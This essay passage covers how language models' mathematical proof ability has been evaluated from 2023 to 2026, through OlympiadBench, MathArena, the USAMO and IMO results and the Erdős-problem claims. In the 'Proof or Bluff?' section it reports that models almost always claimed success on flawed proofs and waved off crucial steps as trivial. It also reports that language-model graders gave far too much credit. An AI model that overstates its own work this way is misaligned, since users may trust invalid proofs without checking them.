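*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, first released in June 2023, is mostly about how people use a model while working on a proof. The participants, from undergraduates to professors, worked on undergraduate-level theorems with help from GPT-4 or one of two older OpenAI models, without knowing which. Over 261 interactions, they rated the answers for correctness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 6. They preferred GPT-4 most often, but a helpful answer could still be a bad proof. One GPT-4 answer got 2 for correctness, meaning it had multiple critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness, because it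 had the structure of a correct proof and named a useful theorem.

Three expert mathematicians also examined the models in longer conversations. They found that the models were weak at algebra, wrote too much and relied too heavily on memorised solutions. Microsoft's olympiad problem needs very little algebra, so it didn't test one of GPT-4's known weaknesses. But the study didn't use olympiad problems and was not designed to measure how often GPT-4 succeeds.

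He, Luo and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring a success rate with *OlympiadBench*, a set of 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from olympiads and from Chinese competitions and entrance exams. A program can mark numerical answers but not proofs, so they checked the answers to a sample of the proof questions by hand. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that also reads images, proved 6 of 81 Chinese competition problems. It could hardly finish a proof within the length limit on the competition problems in English.

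The six successes were simple, classic results, such as the AM-GM inequality, or needed only simple calculations. Microsoft's example fits this pattern, since the recast problem is a short step from AM-GM. GPT-4's proof therefore looks typical of its successes, but successes were rare, at six out of 81, or about 7%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%. Even at about 7%, one attempt at each of 20 such problems would have about a 79% chance of producing at least one correct proof. GPT-4V was a later version than Microsoft's, so the rate is only a rough guide to what Bubeck's team would have seen.

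Neither study reports a result on Problem 2. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2024) used the original version of it in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*. They wrote a complete proof of about 260 lines in Lean and split it into 61 lemmas, which are smaller statements proved on the way to a larger one. They left out any lemma that Lean's automatic tools could prove. GPT-4 had to explain a proof of each lemma in English and then write it in Lean. It got 0% right in both languages, although it had explained 73% of the lemmas correctly for a problem from 1962. After up to ten rounds in which a person pointed out its mistakes, it got 1% right in Lean.

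In all of its attempts on these lemmas, GPT-4 invented Lean results that don't exist, which means that much of its trouble was with Lean. Its failures in English are harder to excuse, even though the lemmas were chosen to be difficult. Yousefzadeh and Cao also found that GPT-4's approach to the whole problem was wrong, so the bad answer that Ma and colleagues printed in 2023 was probably not just an unlucky attempt.

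Yousefzadeh and Cao go further and call the proof in Microsoft's paper incorrect. They write that their work in Lean made it obvious that the proof was "missing a crucial step", but they don't name the step. If they mean the use of AM-GM, one line repairs the proof, so "incomplete" is a better word than "incorrect". Lean rejects any proof with a missing line, even a trivial one. They may instead mean a step that relies on continuity, which only Microsoft's version of the problem allowed. They describe the example as a proof of the 2022 problem and don't mention that Microsoft had recast the problem.

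### New problems, whole papers and human graders

By 2025 several companies offered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models matched top students in contests that ask only for a numerical answer. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) showed that contamination had inflated some of these scores. It compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American contest of this kind, and used human contestants' scores to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did better than expected on the 2024 problems, often by 10% to 20% and in one case by about 40%.

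To limit contamination, Balunovic and colleagues tested models within hours or days of a contest, before a company could train on the problems. This greatly reduces the risk but doesn't quite remove it, because contest problems aren't always new. They found 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 online in similar form. They also collected four answers to each question and published the average, which leaves little room for cherry-picking.

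In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to proofs, using the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO. Models received all six problems as the students had, and made four attempts at each. The four graders had been members of national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection for one, and two of them marked each solution. For the first models tested, the graders did not know which model had written which solution. Under these rules, a single good proof like Microsoft's would have been one of a model's 24 attempts.

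The best of the eleven models, which was released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Petrov and colleagues also tried using language models as graders, but these gave far too much credit, in some cases inflating scores by a factor of up to 22.

Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. They often dismissed a crucial step as trivial without proving it. GPT-4 had also skipped a step in its 2023 sentence about y*, though that step really was easy. In their post *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the false claims of success mattered more than the low scores, because users may trust a plausible proof without checking it. In one example, an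 AI researcher accused the researchers behind the study of faking their results and posted a proof by OpenAI's o3 model to show that it could do better, but that proof was also invalid.

Public models did somewhat better on the problems from the July 2025 IMO. Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick the best one in a knockout tournament that the model judged itself. GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month, averaged 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. One grader looked at some of the rejected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

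The model chose the best of its 32 proofs without access to the solution, and Balunovic and colleagues reported the number. Both facts distinguish this method from the cherry-picking that critics suspected in 2023. A model that can recognise its own best proof is also more useful than one that needs a mathematician to find it.

### The gold medals of July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more capable models that the public couldn't use yet. Each company's model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and former IMO medallists graded them. The IMO officially certified the score of Google DeepMind's model, Gemini Deep Think, but not OpenAI's.

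Readers could examine both companies' proofs, as they could GPT-4's in 2023. They also knew that the models had been given a complete, unaltered exam of new problems. That answers most of the objections to Microsoft's example, including the one about selection, because each model could make only one submission.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) nevertheless gives a good reason not to read too much into the medals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, the coach and grader mentioned earlier. An IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, while the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

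Models had already solved problems of that level. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof, its specialised system for Lean proofs, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof. Epoch AI also found little creativity in the models' solutions. On Problem 1, Chen's solution reduces the general case to a small one in one sentence, while the models' solutions took paragraphs of algebra.

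Epoch AI did see real progress in reliability, since both models produced five proofs without a logical gap on their only submission. Reliability matters more to the dispute over GPT-4 than new abilities do. Critics in 2023 had no reason to think that GPT-4 could regularly write good proofs, and later tests suggest it couldn't. The long-winded solution to Problem 1 also improves on GPT-4's proof in one respect, because GPT-4 left out a line that readers needed.

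### Results from 2026

After the July 2026 IMO, the news agency AFP reported that AI companies claimed perfect scores. It is unclear whether the organisers confirmed them. If they did not, the scores have the same standing as OpenAI's in 2025, and the proofs need the same outside checking.

Better evidence comes from the USAMO in March 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98%, or about 41 points out of 42. A year earlier, the best model scored 30%. A panel of language models graded the solutions first, and the researchers then reviewed every solution by hand because such graders are biased.

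The project also entered models' solutions in two undergraduate contests from late 2025, with the organisers' agreement. The official jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition graded one set without knowing that a language model had written it, so this could not bias their grading. The Putnam competition's jury marked six sets and knew that they came from language models.

*Beyond Benchmarks* also includes a test like the one the first forum reader proposed in 2023. Its 87 questions are based on false versions of claims from recent research papers, and models often respond with supposed proofs of the false statements. A high USAMO score doesn't reveal this problem, because olympiads never include false statements to prove.

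### The Erdős problems

Bubeck was later at the centre of a dispute about what a model had achieved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which ones are open. In October 2025 Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to a number of them. It had found the solutions in published papers, but many readers took the post to mean that GPT-5 had proved something new.

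Bloom objected that this misrepresented the result. When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Bubeck replied that he had not meant to mislead anyone and that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature. He thought this was still valuable, because searching the literature is hard.

He had a point about the search, since GPT-5 had found papers that the list's maintainer had missed. But "found solutions" is a poor description when the problems are famous for being unsolved. GPT-5's achievement here was to find published answers, and in 2023 Bubeck had wanted to avoid questions that had them.

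Outsiders could check this claim faster than the one about the olympiad proof. Anyone who opened the papers could see that the solutions were old, and Bloom corrected the claim almost immediately. Checking GPT-4's proof took some algebra and an argument on a forum, although readers settled the quoted case within the month. They could not check how many attempts Microsoft had made.

Models have since produced new solutions to Erdős problems, but confirming that a solution is new can take some searching. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several, with formal versions in Lean, which checks whether a proof is valid but not whether one has already been published. Liu notes that one of the problems, number 397, turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

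Checking has also become a much bigger job. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about half of them unverified. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. This time OpenAI said how many problems the model had tried, about 4,000.
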